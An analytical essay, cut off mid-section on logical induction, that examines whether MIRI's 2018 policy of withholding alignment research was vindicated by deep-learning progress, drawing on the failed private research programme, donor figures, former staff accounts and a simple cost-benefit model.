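# Did deep-learning progress since 2018 vindicate or undercut secrecy in AI alignment research?

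## The 2018 decision to withhold research, and how to judge it

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their makers or users intend, while capabilities research aims to increase what those systems can do. The two overlap because an insight into how a machine learns or plans may help one engineer control the machine and another build a more powerful one. On 22 November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its new results private, partly for that reason. AI has since advanced very fast, mainly through larger training runs, more data and better engineering. Whether this progress vindicates or undercuts the secrecy depends on what the secrecy was for, and MIRI had several purposes in mind.

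### MIRI, agent foundations and deep learning

MIRI dates its turn to alignment to about 2003, when its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided he had been wrong to think that greater intelligence implies greater morality. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations: mathematical and conceptual work on what reasoning, goals and decisions are for an agent that is part of the world it acts in. Standard theory tends to place the agent outside its environment, whereas a real machine is inside its environment, is much smaller than it, and has to reason about itself. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) includes the problem of logical uncertainty, which is how to hold sensible degrees of belief about mathematical statements that one has neither proved nor refuted. In *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares gave the premise of the work, which is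 that progress in AI will one day produce agents that match or exceed human-level general intelligence, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Most of the field was instead working on deep learning. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers don't write the rules the network follows. A training program runs the network on some examples, measures the error, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. This procedure is called gradient descent. If θ stands for the parameters, L(θ) for the error and η for a small step size, each round replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Engineers can often improve the result by scaling, which means training with more computation, data and parameters. They don't need a theory of how the finished network works internally, and they mostly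 don't have one.

That gap worried MIRI. In *2018 Update*, the post that announced the new policy, Soares (2018) argued that training a large system to optimize for a target gives no assurance that the system will internally optimize for that target. For example, evolution selected human ancestors for spreading their genes but produced people who use birth control. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, saw the remedy as what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. He pointed out that subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but doesn't confuse an ordinary student today, because later mathematicians developed coherent concepts and passed them on. MIRI wanted the same clarity for words like "optimization", and in its newest projects it looked for an alternative to gradient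 descent that people could understand from the ground up.

### The policy and its five reasons

Under the new rule, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI could still publish a result, but somebody now had to argue for it, usually by citing a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI was already cautious about publishing before 2018. A year and a half earlier, in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), it said it was taking one exploratory programme out of public view for at least the rest of that year, to lower the risk of "marginally shortening AGI timelines" and to spare researchers from weighing the danger of each new result. Anna Salamon, a board member whom Soares quotes, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to check that logical induction, its best-known theoretical result, wasn't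 dangerous before releasing it, although the work involved no practical engineering. In 2018, MIRI extended this caution from particular projects to the whole institute by default.

Soares gave five reasons, which come to this:

1. MIRI is in a hurry to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.
2. Half-formed thoughts are of little use to outsiders. Physicists got much more from Maxwell's equations than from Faraday's laboratory notebooks.
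3. Researchers reach the critical insights sooner if they are not writing for a wide audience or defending their intuitions to it.
4. It is reasonable to be anxious that deconfusion might lead to capabilities insights, and researchers think more freely when they can set that anxiety aside.
5. Even where the anxiety turns out to be silly, it helps to deal with it later. A researcher has to assess the danger before an idea leaves the institute, and no longer before mentioning it to a colleague.

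Of the five reasons for withholding research, only the worry about capabilities depends on deconfusion research actually being dangerous. The others concern speed, focus and freedom to think, and the history of deep learning has little bearing on most of them. Showing that no theory of agency ever sped up a language model answers only one of the five, though probably the one most people remember.

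However, the reasons are less independent than the list suggests. Soares reported that many MIRI researchers flinched away from ideas whose implications for capabilities they hadn't yet thought through, and that they brainstormed longer and more widely in closed retreats, where they knew nothing would get out. In *On MIRI's new research directions*, a forum thread about the announcement, the commenter Davidmanheim replied to Bensinger (2018) that he recognised the same difficulty from biosecurity, where people also separate what they think about from what they discuss. The effect is therefore believable, but the evidence for it at MIRI consists of researchers' own impressions, with no comparison of what they produced in open and closed conditions. The researchers flinched because they feared helping capabilities. If that fear had been groundless, MIRI could in principle have talked them out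 of it and kept publishing. Soares argued that nobody can certify an idea as harmless in advance, because it is so hard to know what will follow from it in five or ten years. The argument from free thinking therefore depends on the argument from danger. The argument from focus does not, since it rests on the observations that early-stage science has often come from solitary or isolated people and that startup founders praise working in stealth. Soares did not consider focus a major reason on its own.

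Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to attract and evaluate new researchers. People elsewhere would lose insights that might have sped up their work, and MIRI would lose their feedback. Donors would have less information for judging MIRI's work, and secrecy would cause social friction and add overhead. Soares expected these drawbacks "to be substantial". He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about slowing outsiders down, but he thought MIRI would probably bear the other drawbacks in full. These concerns had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. He thought it could do so now because money was less tight and other groups were already doing the outreach.

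Readers raised drawbacks that he had not addressed. In the thread under Bensinger's link, Donald Hobson argued that a bright student who might join MIRI in five years learns to think along the right lines by reading what MIRI writes, including rough scraps. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on agents of limited ambition, did not want to laboriously rediscover what MIRI already knew. Ben Pace called the policy "a very bad strategy" for building a field, but in the same comment found it sensible for an institute that had decided to do only research. That last judgement seems right, and it shows how much the case for the policy depended on the research going well. Soares had predicted a significant net speed-up, but in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) he wrote that the main withheld project had "largely failed".

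### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

To explain the worry about capabilities, Soares described two mathematical ideas that an inventor might have come upon.

One possibility is that alignment insights are like interval arithmetic. An ordinary computer calculation rounds each number, so errors accumulate unnoticed. Interval arithmetic instead carries a lower and an upper bound through every step. For the square root of 2 to two decimal places, the machine stores the pair 1.41 and 1.42 rather than the single value 1.41. Squaring them gives 1.9881 and 2.0164, and the true answer, 2, must lie between them. This guarantee takes extra computation, so nobody would use the method for speed. If alignment insights are similar, they make AI safer without creating a new way to build AGI, and Soares thought MIRI should then distribute them as widely as possible.

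The other is probability theory. It can't by itself distinguish a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. But probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and they still shape how researchers understand their algorithms. An alignment insight of this type would be an infohazard, true information whose spread could cause harm, even though it looked like pure theory when it was discovered. Soares wrote that in that case it is much less clear that sharing the insight widely does good.

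A researcher with a new result can't easily tell which of these it resembles. Soares concluded that MIRI should be conservative and delay release, perhaps for a very long time. But in his own example, Pascal and Fermat worked out the beginnings of probability theory in 1654, some three centuries before anyone trained a neural network. If conceptual insights take anything like that long to become useful in engineering, they can hasten AGI only if AGI is a long way off.

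### What the announcement granted about deep learning

Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, it was less plausible that MIRI's results could influence capabilities research, and most of their value would come from applying them directly to deep-learning systems. The danger that secrecy guards against therefore shrinks as timelines shorten. He did not act on this possibility because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was "safe only in worlds where timelines are short".

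The success of deep learning is evidence that the world is the kind in which, by Soares's account, the worry about capabilities mattered least. This is consistent with the reasoning of 2018, because the policy was a precaution in case the world was of the slower kind.

In the second easily missed passage, on what AGI requires, Soares wrote that humanity could "hill-climb its way to AGI" without a coherent idea of what optimization is. To hill-climb is to improve something by small steps, keeping the changes that help, with no overall plan. Evolution produced human intelligence this way, and gradient descent is a much faster procedure of the same general type. Soares thought that people might well reach AGI like this, which was what frightened him. Commentators have often credited MIRI with a different view, that nobody can build AGI without deep new insights. In the thread under Bensinger's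 link, for example, the commenter rk summarised a "MIRI-ish view" on which intelligence possibly "needs lots of fundamental insights".

The objection that AI progress never needed MIRI's concepts repeats a point MIRI made in its 2018 announcement. It does not settle whether secrecy was justified, because an unnecessary concept may still speed up progress. The point also gives defenders of the policy little support. If engineers can reach AGI by hill-climbing, withholding the concepts does not prevent AGI and can at most avoid hastening it.

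### What people knew in 2018

Outside MIRI, the announcement looked unusual but not absurd. Computer scientists were used to posting their papers online, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop openly publishing everything it found. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. In his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2018) put his comments under the words "Secrecy is not so crazy" and reported that many AI researchers were privately wondering when to keep work to themselves. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI had already predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its "traditional publishing". The theory was unsettled too. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI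 Development*, had found the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial and the longer-term ones complex.

The same issue of Clark's newsletter opened with GPipe, software that Google researchers had built to spread one very large network across many chips. They had used it to raise the record on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from 82.7% to 84.3%. The winning network had 4 million parameters in 2014 and 145.8 million in 2017; GPipe could handle almost 2 billion. The researchers took the result as support for the hypothesis that bigger models and more computation give better models. MIRI had drawn a similar lesson from AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. In its 2017 strategy post, MIRI observed that contemporary techniques with "copious compute" had met surprisingly few obstacles, and it lowered its estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs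 AI needed to reach human performance in other domains. It still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035.

The evidence for scale was public, and MIRI had read it, but it was rather thin. A gain of 1.6 percentage points at recognising photographs is a weak reason to expect general intelligence from larger networks, and Go is a game with perfect information and an exact score. A careful person in November 2018 could have thought that deep learning would lead all the way to AGI, or that it would stall until somebody had a new idea. There is some tension in making research more private just after concluding that breakthroughs matter less, but no contradiction, because losing even a little time does more harm if AGI may come soon.

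### Four tests

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) when publishing research helps people who would do harm with it more than people who would prevent the harm. Much depends on counterfactual possession (whether the reader would have got the knowledge anyway) and on absorption and application capacity (whether the reader can understand the work and use it). Publication makes the most difference to readers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply an idea but not to find it themselves. The paper is mainly about deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends the framework to people who cause harm through negligence or because they put other goals ahead of the risks. That case is much closer to MIRI's fear, which was of an ambitious AI laboratory.

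Applied to MIRI, the framework leads to four questions.

- Did AI progress run through the kind of insight that MIRI withheld?
- Did the withheld work contain anything usable?
- Did anyone use comparable work that alignment researchers published?
- What did the secrecy cost?

How progress happened is the easiest of these to establish, because the methods behind modern systems are largely public up to the early 2020s. If the important advances were bigger training runs and engineering refinements, there were few ways a theory of agency could have done harm. This cannot rule out the possibility that such a theory would have offered a shortcut nobody took.

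Outsiders depend largely on what MIRI's own people have since said about the contents of the withheld work. Their testimony has been unflattering, so it deserves some weight.

Published alignment research is the closest available comparison for the work MIRI withheld. Agent-foundations papers appeared before and after 2018, and other alignment researchers openly published techniques that bear directly on deep learning. If MIRI's fear was sound, some of this work should have produced capabilities externalities, which are increases in general capabilities caused by safety research. The importance of an externality depends on counterfactual acceleration, or how much sooner an advance came because of a given piece of work, allowing for others finding it anyway. A citation in a capabilities paper is not enough to show this. The comparison is also biased, since MIRI and others published what they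 had already judged to be safe.

The harm from secrecy is the hardest to measure because it consists largely of things that didn't happen, such as a student who never took up the subject or a flaw that no outside reader could point out.

Answers to these questions show whether the policy turned out to be right, but not whether it was prudent given what people knew in 2018. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee called a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" and added that it had resulted in essentially nothing. The two claims are consistent, but this is a comfortable judgement for an institution to make about itself, because no outcome could overturn it. A defence of the policy as prudent needs some estimate of the odds and stakes as they looked at the time.

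### A rough calculation

A simple inequality makes the estimate explicit. For a single insight, let p be the chance that it is useful for capabilities. Let q be the chance that, if it is useful, somebody uses it because of the publication before finding it independently. Let T be the number of months by which AGI then arrives sooner, and let C be the net cost of withholding the insight, in the same unit. Withholding is worthwhile when

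p × q × T > C.

If, for illustration, p is 5%, q is 30% and T is 6 months, then p × q × T = 0.05 × 0.30 × 6 = 0.09 months, or about 2.7 days. MIRI should then keep the insight private if doing so loses less time than that.

Researchers can estimate T by measuring a method's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less computation it needs to match an older method's performance. If the computation used in the largest training runs doubles every D months, a gain of G saves about D × log₂(G) months of waiting for bigger machines. With a doubling time of six months, also an illustrative figure, a method that halves the computation required saves six months, and one that cuts it to a quarter saves a year.

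The expected loss of 2.7 days from publishing falls on everyone working on alignment, because AGI would come sooner, whereas withholding slows only those who would have used the insight. If 200 people work on alignment, they lose 540 researcher-days in total. If secrecy leads five outsiders to spend six months each rediscovering the insight, they lose about 900, and MIRI should publish. But if p is 10% rather than 5%, the expected loss from publishing doubles to 1,080 researcher-days, and MIRI should withhold. Nobody in 2018 could have told 5% from 10%, so careful people could reasonably disagree about the policy.

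There is particular reason to doubt the value of q. Soares argued that sharing work such as logical induction did little good because machine-learning researchers were not using it. That also suggests sharing it did little harm, since an idea too raw for a sympathetic colleague to build on is usually too raw for a competitor. Both sides of the inequality therefore shrink together. But the strongest laboratories can apply almost anything they understand, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that when only a handful of scientists could have produced a piece of knowledge, the Goldilocks zone widens to include even very capable readers. They also warn against lowering the estimate because some other group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned that way, everything would be published, so they suggest that each researcher ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

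C can also be negative. Soares expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research on balance. If he was right, and the gain outweighed the losses to everyone else, withholding was correct even if p was zero. The case for the policy then depends on how productive a closed institute is, and hardly at all on the fear about capabilities.

A rare case can also account for most of the average. If the first example included a one-in-a-thousand chance that an insight brings AGI forward by ten years, that chance alone would contribute 0.12 months, more than the 0.09 from all the ordinary possibilities together. A few years in which published ideas did no visible harm can considerably lower the estimate for ordinary insights, but they provide very little evidence about an event that rare.

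## MIRI's withheld research programme, 2017 to 2020

In 2017 MIRI started the programme it most wanted to keep private, and by the end of 2020 it had largely abandoned the work. Outsiders know about the programme from fundraising posts, annual reviews and the recollections of a few people who worked there. These sources describe what MIRI was aiming for and how the programme ended, but they contain almost none of its technical results.

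### What MIRI was trying to build

The programme came out of separate ideas by Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor in about 2015. Soares described the new directions only in broad themes in 2018. The most ambitious was a search for new low-level foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent works on an enormous range of tasks, and Soares wanted a method that was equally general but that people could also understand and aim. He wasn't trying to beat existing methods on speed or use of computing power.

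MIRI was also looking for parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition". Programmers could already write readable AI systems by hand-coding symbols and rules, but those systems never handled untidy inputs such as photographs well. Neural networks handle them much better but are hard to read. Soares hoped to avoid handwritten rules without entirely abandoning the kind of processing that networks do. He also wanted to use software experiments to study deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet studied that way. He thought the work might shed light on questions such as whether there is a loophole-free way to limit the amount of optimization happening inside an optimizer.

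The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language in which programmers build programs out of mathematical functions, and often thought about it in terms of type theory. A type specifies what kind of thing a piece of a program takes in and gives back, and the compiler rejects a program whose pieces don't fit. In most languages, the type of a function that joins two lists records only that two lists go in and one comes out. In a dependent type system, which MIRI (2019) listed as useful experience for applicants, the type can also record that lists of length m and n produce a list of length m + n. A version that drops an item then fails to compile. A sufficiently detailed type is a theorem about the program, and the program is its proof. Soares could therefore promise engineers clear feedback on their work, because they could see whether the code passed the compiler's checks and whether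 a claim had a proof. This approach is attractive for alignment because nobody can prove much about what a large trained network will do. MIRI has not made public which properties it hoped to prove. In a public question-and-answer session, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris, who worked on the private research, could say only that it involved various kinds of mathematics and "implementing things related to the math".

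The new research changed whom MIRI could hire. Agent foundations had needed a rare type of mathematician, but Soares believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work. He wanted people as able as a high-end Google programmer, but didn't require a doctorate or machine learning experience. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to add about ten research staff over two years. Its hires included Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer who wanted programming languages to be fast and also support strong formal guarantees.

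### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

MIRI's spending more than tripled during the programme, while it reported less and less hope for the new directions. The figures below come from MIRI's review of 2018 and its later updates, and cover the whole institute, including public research and recruitment.

| Year | Spending | MIRI's description of the new research |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $2.1 million | projects begin |
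| 2018 | just over $3.75 million | "steady and significant" progress, but significantly slower than MIRI wanted |
| 2019 | around $6 million | "steady progress", but slower than expected |
| 2020 | slightly above $7.4 million | "largely failed" |

MIRI was still optimistic in December 2019. It had eight new research staff and a ninth on the way, for a research team of 20, and it expected to add about ten more by the end of 2021. Soares told donors he felt less confused each week than the week before. He gave the example of noticing that order theory, the mathematics of relations such as "comes before" and "is contained in", was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He admitted he had expected exciting results sooner and had instead spent the time clarifying his own concepts, but he still thought such results would come "reasonably soon".

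A report like that is hard to interpret, because researchers can feel less confused every week whether they are making progress or building an elegant theory that won't work. Soares acknowledged that his description was very abstract, and donors had nothing more concrete to judge by.

A year later, neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the main project to keep putting their main efforts into it. In MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that he was unsure whether the team had implemented the project badly, the domain was inherently too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. He also thought the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory.

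MIRI also spent heavily in 2020, mainly because it moved staff out of Berkeley and took precautions during the pandemic. It later reported that its annual spending between 2019 and 2024 peaked that year at $7.7 million, so the final total was evidently a little higher than the December estimate.

### After the programme

At least one result from these years should have been publishable. While working mainly on the new directions, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an agent can trust a successor that reasons in the same way it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." In its fundraising post the same month, MIRI (2018) ranked the forthcoming paper above the smaller results it had just released. MIRI still listed the paper as forthcoming in its review of 2018, and did not include it among its main write-ups for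 2019 and 2020. No technical account of the wider programme seems to have appeared since either.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while supporting its older research on a smaller scale. In 2023 it turned to policy and communications. Malo Bourgon, by then its chief executive, said the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough, so MIRI would work for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Research continued at a lower priority, and a member of MIRI's communications team told Roko, a forum user, that there was still some alignment research, "though much less than before".

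Deep learning was part of the reason MIRI changed its strategy. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and made them think it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. Most of MIRI's researchers estimated the time to AGI in a poll that autumn, and the median was nine years. Soares had thought in 2018 that leaked theoretical insights would matter least in a situation close to this one. MIRI's change of strategy therefore weakened its original case for secrecy, although Soares still let his fear of helping capabilities influence how he shared his own ideas.

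In 2025 the employee defended a research push of "2020/2021" despite its lack of results, but did not say which programme it was. The employee described an ambitious project with many people and a speculative idea, which fits the 2017 programme well, and MIRI's team was at its largest in 2020. The dates fit badly, because the programme's leaders had moved on by the end of 2020. The employee was most likely giving loose dates for the end of the same programme, but could have meant a later effort that MIRI has not described elsewhere. There is not enough evidence to count the push as a second failure.

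The same employee thought people slightly overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. That fear was the reason for the closed-by-default policy, but MIRI withheld full lists of outputs and costs because it preferred donors who would fund varied, risky experiments without requiring a justification for each.

### Would a scaling laboratory have wanted it?

The leading AI laboratories still use gradient descent, which the programme was meant to replace, so the programme's results were probably of little use to them. The replacement never worked, so nobody could have leaked a working alternative to gradient descent. Soares himself did not expect the new algorithms to distinguish cat pictures from other pictures any time soon, and guessed that most outsiders would see the work as purely academic.

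But that is only clear in hindsight. If the programme had succeeded, MIRI would have had a new, general-purpose method of optimization, and few alignment results would be more likely to interest a capabilities researcher. Soares could reasonably worry about this in 2018 even if success was unlikely. Even a failed project might have produced ideas that could matter to people who train networks, such as a useful way to describe how a system represents its goals.

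Nobody outside MIRI can check whether the withheld research was dangerous, or even interesting. The 2018 policy left room for a compromise, because Soares mentioned sharing some findings with other closed safety groups. A few trusted readers could have judged the material without MIRI releasing it to everyone.

Other researchers also lost the chance to learn which approaches had failed. How useful or dangerous that information would be depends on which of Soares's three explanations is right. If the theory was wrong, people looking for alternatives to deep learning would benefit from knowing that, and a description would probably give little away. If MIRI had a good theory and implemented it badly, somebody else might succeed with it, so publishing it would be more useful but, on MIRI's reasoning, also more dangerous. Since Soares couldn't tell which had happened, he had a reason to keep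 quiet about the failure too.

### Donors and reviewers

Secrecy made it harder for MIRI to raise money. Its December 2019 campaign raised $601,120 towards a goal of $1 million, down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017, according to *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020). Several donors told MIRI that they disagreed with nondisclosure by default or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities.

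These figures are easy to overinterpret. MIRI also mentioned the lower price of the cryptocurrency ether, changes to American tax law, fewer matching schemes and the absence of any gift over $100,000, and it did not know how much each factor had mattered. The 2017 campaign had coincided with a cryptocurrency boom. Total contributions for 2018 fell by only 12%, to just over $5.1 million. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from everybody else. It felt secure enough not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter. The secrecy probably lost MIRI some individual donors without seriously shrinking its budget, and left it more dependent on how a few large funders judged its work.

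A prominent 2019 review of the alignment field argued that funders can't distinguish researchers with valuable secrets from researchers who have produced nothing, so paying for secret work on trust invites abuse. One reader replied that outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work even when it was public, because most of academia and industry took no interest. The reader was reassured that MIRI admitted to slow progress, and worried that without such reports people might learn years later that the researchers had long thought the work was doomed. About a year later, MIRI itself announced that the programme had failed, though it could have kept reporting steady progress. This is evidence against bad faith, but it doesn't help anyone judge the quality of the research.

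Secrecy also ended a useful form of accountability. MIRI had publicly predicted how much progress it would make in 2018 in five areas of agent foundations. Scott Garrabrant, who led that research, later scored the published results below the prediction in three areas and equal to it in two. MIRI warned that these scores were a poor guide to its overall progress, because more of the work had stayed private than Garrabrant expected. It then stopped registering predictions because it was too hard to foresee what it would disclose. The employee who answered questions in 2025 believed that MIRI's internal estimates of its projects' chances had been "pretty calibrated", meaning that the projects succeeded about as often as staff expected. MIRI no longer had a public record against which others could check this.

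### Talk between colleagues

Soares had defended secrecy partly because it would let researchers share half-formed ideas with each other before anyone assessed the danger. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described much less openness in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). She wrote that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. She said it told her and other researchers not even to ask what their colleagues were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were instead supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could put people with similar interests in touch.

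Her account also covers the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops with MIRI, and the wider social circle around both. She wrote that people had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, saying that discussing it could bring AGI closer. She linked the habit of treating ordinary writing as potentially catastrophic to a severe mental-health crisis she had in 2017. A psychiatrist who commented on the post disputed much of this and blamed a different social group she had belonged to. The thread doesn't contain enough evidence to determine what caused her illness, and secrecy was only one part of the environment she described.

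The replies about secrecy itself were more useful. Some readers thought it absurd to stop alignment researchers from talking to each other, since they were the people who most needed to think well. Others pointed out that military and intelligence organisations routinely give staff only the information they need, because even trustworthy people make mistakes. One reader added that an institute has to set its rules in advance because it may be too late once somebody has a dangerous secret. Taylor answered that the rule concealed only who was working on a secret project, and that knowing this would tell an outsider almost nothing about AI. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying which one.

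Her objection to that particular rule seems right. The comparison with military work is also weak because an organisation that already has a plan can divide it into parts and give each person one, while MIRI was still looking for the basic concepts. Soares himself said the encouraging moments came when seemingly unrelated strands of research turned out to be connected. Researchers who didn't know about each other's projects were less likely to notice such connections.

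Taylor left before the 2018 announcement, so her account doesn't establish what the rules were afterwards. Some indirect evidence suggests a similar problem. One of the people who interviewed Thomas Kwa about a later MIRI project had heard former employees complain that they had to build a component without knowing what it was for, and Kwa had heard similar things.

### Thomas Kwa's account of a later project

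Kwa worked from September 2022 to September 2023 on a small team that Soares mentored. The team first studied the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a point where an AI's capabilities carry over to new situations but its alignment does not. It later tried to understand idealized forms of goal-directed thinking. This project was separate from the 2017 programme, but staff have described it in far more detail, so it shows more clearly how secrecy worked in practice.

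Kwa (2023) recalled in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* that Soares would not tell the team most of his specific ideas because they were too close to capabilities insights. Soares saw some benefit in sharing them but thought the team too unlikely to succeed to make it worth the risk. The ideas he did share had to stay inside the group unless he approved. Because the project was meant to help members absorb his way of thinking, they could not easily tell which later ideas derived from his. Before discussing an idea outside the group, a member needed a long conversation about where it had come from, so it was often easier to say nothing. Soares later replied that the team's obligation was to the judgement of its leader, Vivek Hebbar, and not to him, though he accepted that the others might not have understood this. Some of the caution may therefore have come from confusion about the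 rules.

The worry was that this way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up capabilities. Kwa later gave rough estimates of the risk, close to the p and q in the previous section's calculation. Kwa put the chance that the mindset was useful at perhaps 15%, and the chance that it would spread at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if it talked to many people without publishing. Talking widely would then raise the risk from about 2% to 7.5%. Earlier, with more confidence in the methods, Kwa would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, for a rise from about 7% to 22.5%. After a disappointing year, Kwa's estimate of the benefit of secrecy had therefore fallen by two-thirds. Kwa added that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases.

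Kwa concluded that the team had been too cautious. When its members finally discussed the work with Shlegeris, who had by then left MIRI, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have quit sooner if they had talked earlier. Kwa suggested that a project like this should be fairly open until it starts to produce impressive results, and only then become private. This is the opposite of the argument that secrecy must come first. Which approach is better depends on whether a dangerous insight arrives gradually or all at once, and Kwa thought a sudden breakthrough unlikely. The slow progress of both MIRI projects fits this view, but neither reached a breakthrough, so they can't show how one would arrive.

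Team members disagreed about the rules. Jeremy Gillen found them basically reasonable and had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, but he too thought the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He estimated that poor communication with Soares had roughly halved the project's speed. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and the schedule, under which members talked to Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of six. Secrecy made these problems worse, but the project would have struggled even without it.

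### Did secrecy help to cause the failure?

Soares gave three explanations for the failure of the 2017 programme, none of which was secrecy. He had expected secrecy to speed up the research, and there was no open version of the project to compare it with.

Some of the problems he had predicted were clearly not decisive. MIRI came close to its hiring target and spent more each year, even though donations fell in 2018. Its published research also progressed more slowly than Garrabrant had predicted, so openness did not guarantee speed. The MIRI employee who wrote in 2025 called the agent foundations team, whose work was largely public, a "slam dunk". The private programme failed, but its task was much harder. Agent foundations could succeed by clarifying a concept, whereas the private programme needed to find a practical replacement for the most successful method in AI, and most attempts at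 that would fail under any publication policy.

There is better evidence that the way MIRI worked delayed the discovery of the failure. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in rural quarantine groups. MIRI reported that they got feedback faster, did more experiments on the questions that mattered to their decisions, and changed course more often. The biggest change was to abandon the 2017 directions. This partly supports seclusion, because the groups were even more cut off from the outside world than before. But closer contact among the researchers seems to be what helped, and the rule Taylor described would have restricted that contact.

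Outside criticism might also have helped, as it did when Kwa's team spoke to Shlegeris. On the available evidence, the difficulty of the task is enough to explain why the programme failed, and secrecy is a plausible reason why MIRI took three years to find out that it had. Even a year's delay would have wasted a lot of researchers' time, since MIRI had a research team of 20 by early 2020 and this programme was its largest focus.

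## Agent-foundations results that were published

Outsiders can examine almost none of MIRI's withheld research, but MIRI and researchers close to it published a good deal of agent-foundations work before and after 2018, which serves as an imperfect control group. If theories of reasoning and agency tend to speed up capabilities, engineers should by now be using some of the published ones to train or run AI systems. Logical induction is the best test because MIRI considered it a major result and worried about it before publishing it in September 2016.

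### What logical induction does

You may be unsure what a computer will output because you don't know its input, or because you know the program and the input but haven't had time to work out the result. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the second kind of uncertainty with a program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, a question that calculating can help answer but observing the world can't.

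Ordinary probability theory deals only with the first kind of uncertainty, because it in effect assumes a reasoner who has already worked out all of mathematics. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. In formal logic, any statement implies any true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

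Garrabrant and colleagues used a market to define a standard for reasoners who haven't worked out every consequence of what they know. Each mathematical statement φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share and must buy and sell at that price, so a price of 75 cents represents 75% confidence that φ is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly releases results. By day n it might have released every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

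The traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. On day n, a trader produces a strategy for buying and selling. It must be "efficiently computable", meaning that the time it takes to produce the strategy grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. To value a trader's holdings before all the proofs are available, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent, by simple Boolean logic, with the theorems released so far. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses.

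For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem-prover proves the statement on day 100, the trader never risks more than about $50. After that, every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader makes 50 cents a day forever.

Traders can also make money through arbitrage, profiting from inconsistent prices without knowing which statements are true. Suppose there is a proof of "φ or ψ" but no proof of either alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together and are worth at least $10 whichever statement is true.

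A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Several good habits follow from this one condition:

- The price of each statement eventually settles, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it cheaply and selling it at a higher price.
- The reasoner learns to get ahead of the theorem-prover. If a program can quickly write down a series of true statements that are very slow to prove, a trader could buy them cheaply and wait for the proofs. The price of the nth statement on day n must therefore approach $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after enough of them had checked out.
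- If no efficient method can predict the later digits of π, the reasoner learns to give about 10% to the claim that a given one is a 7.

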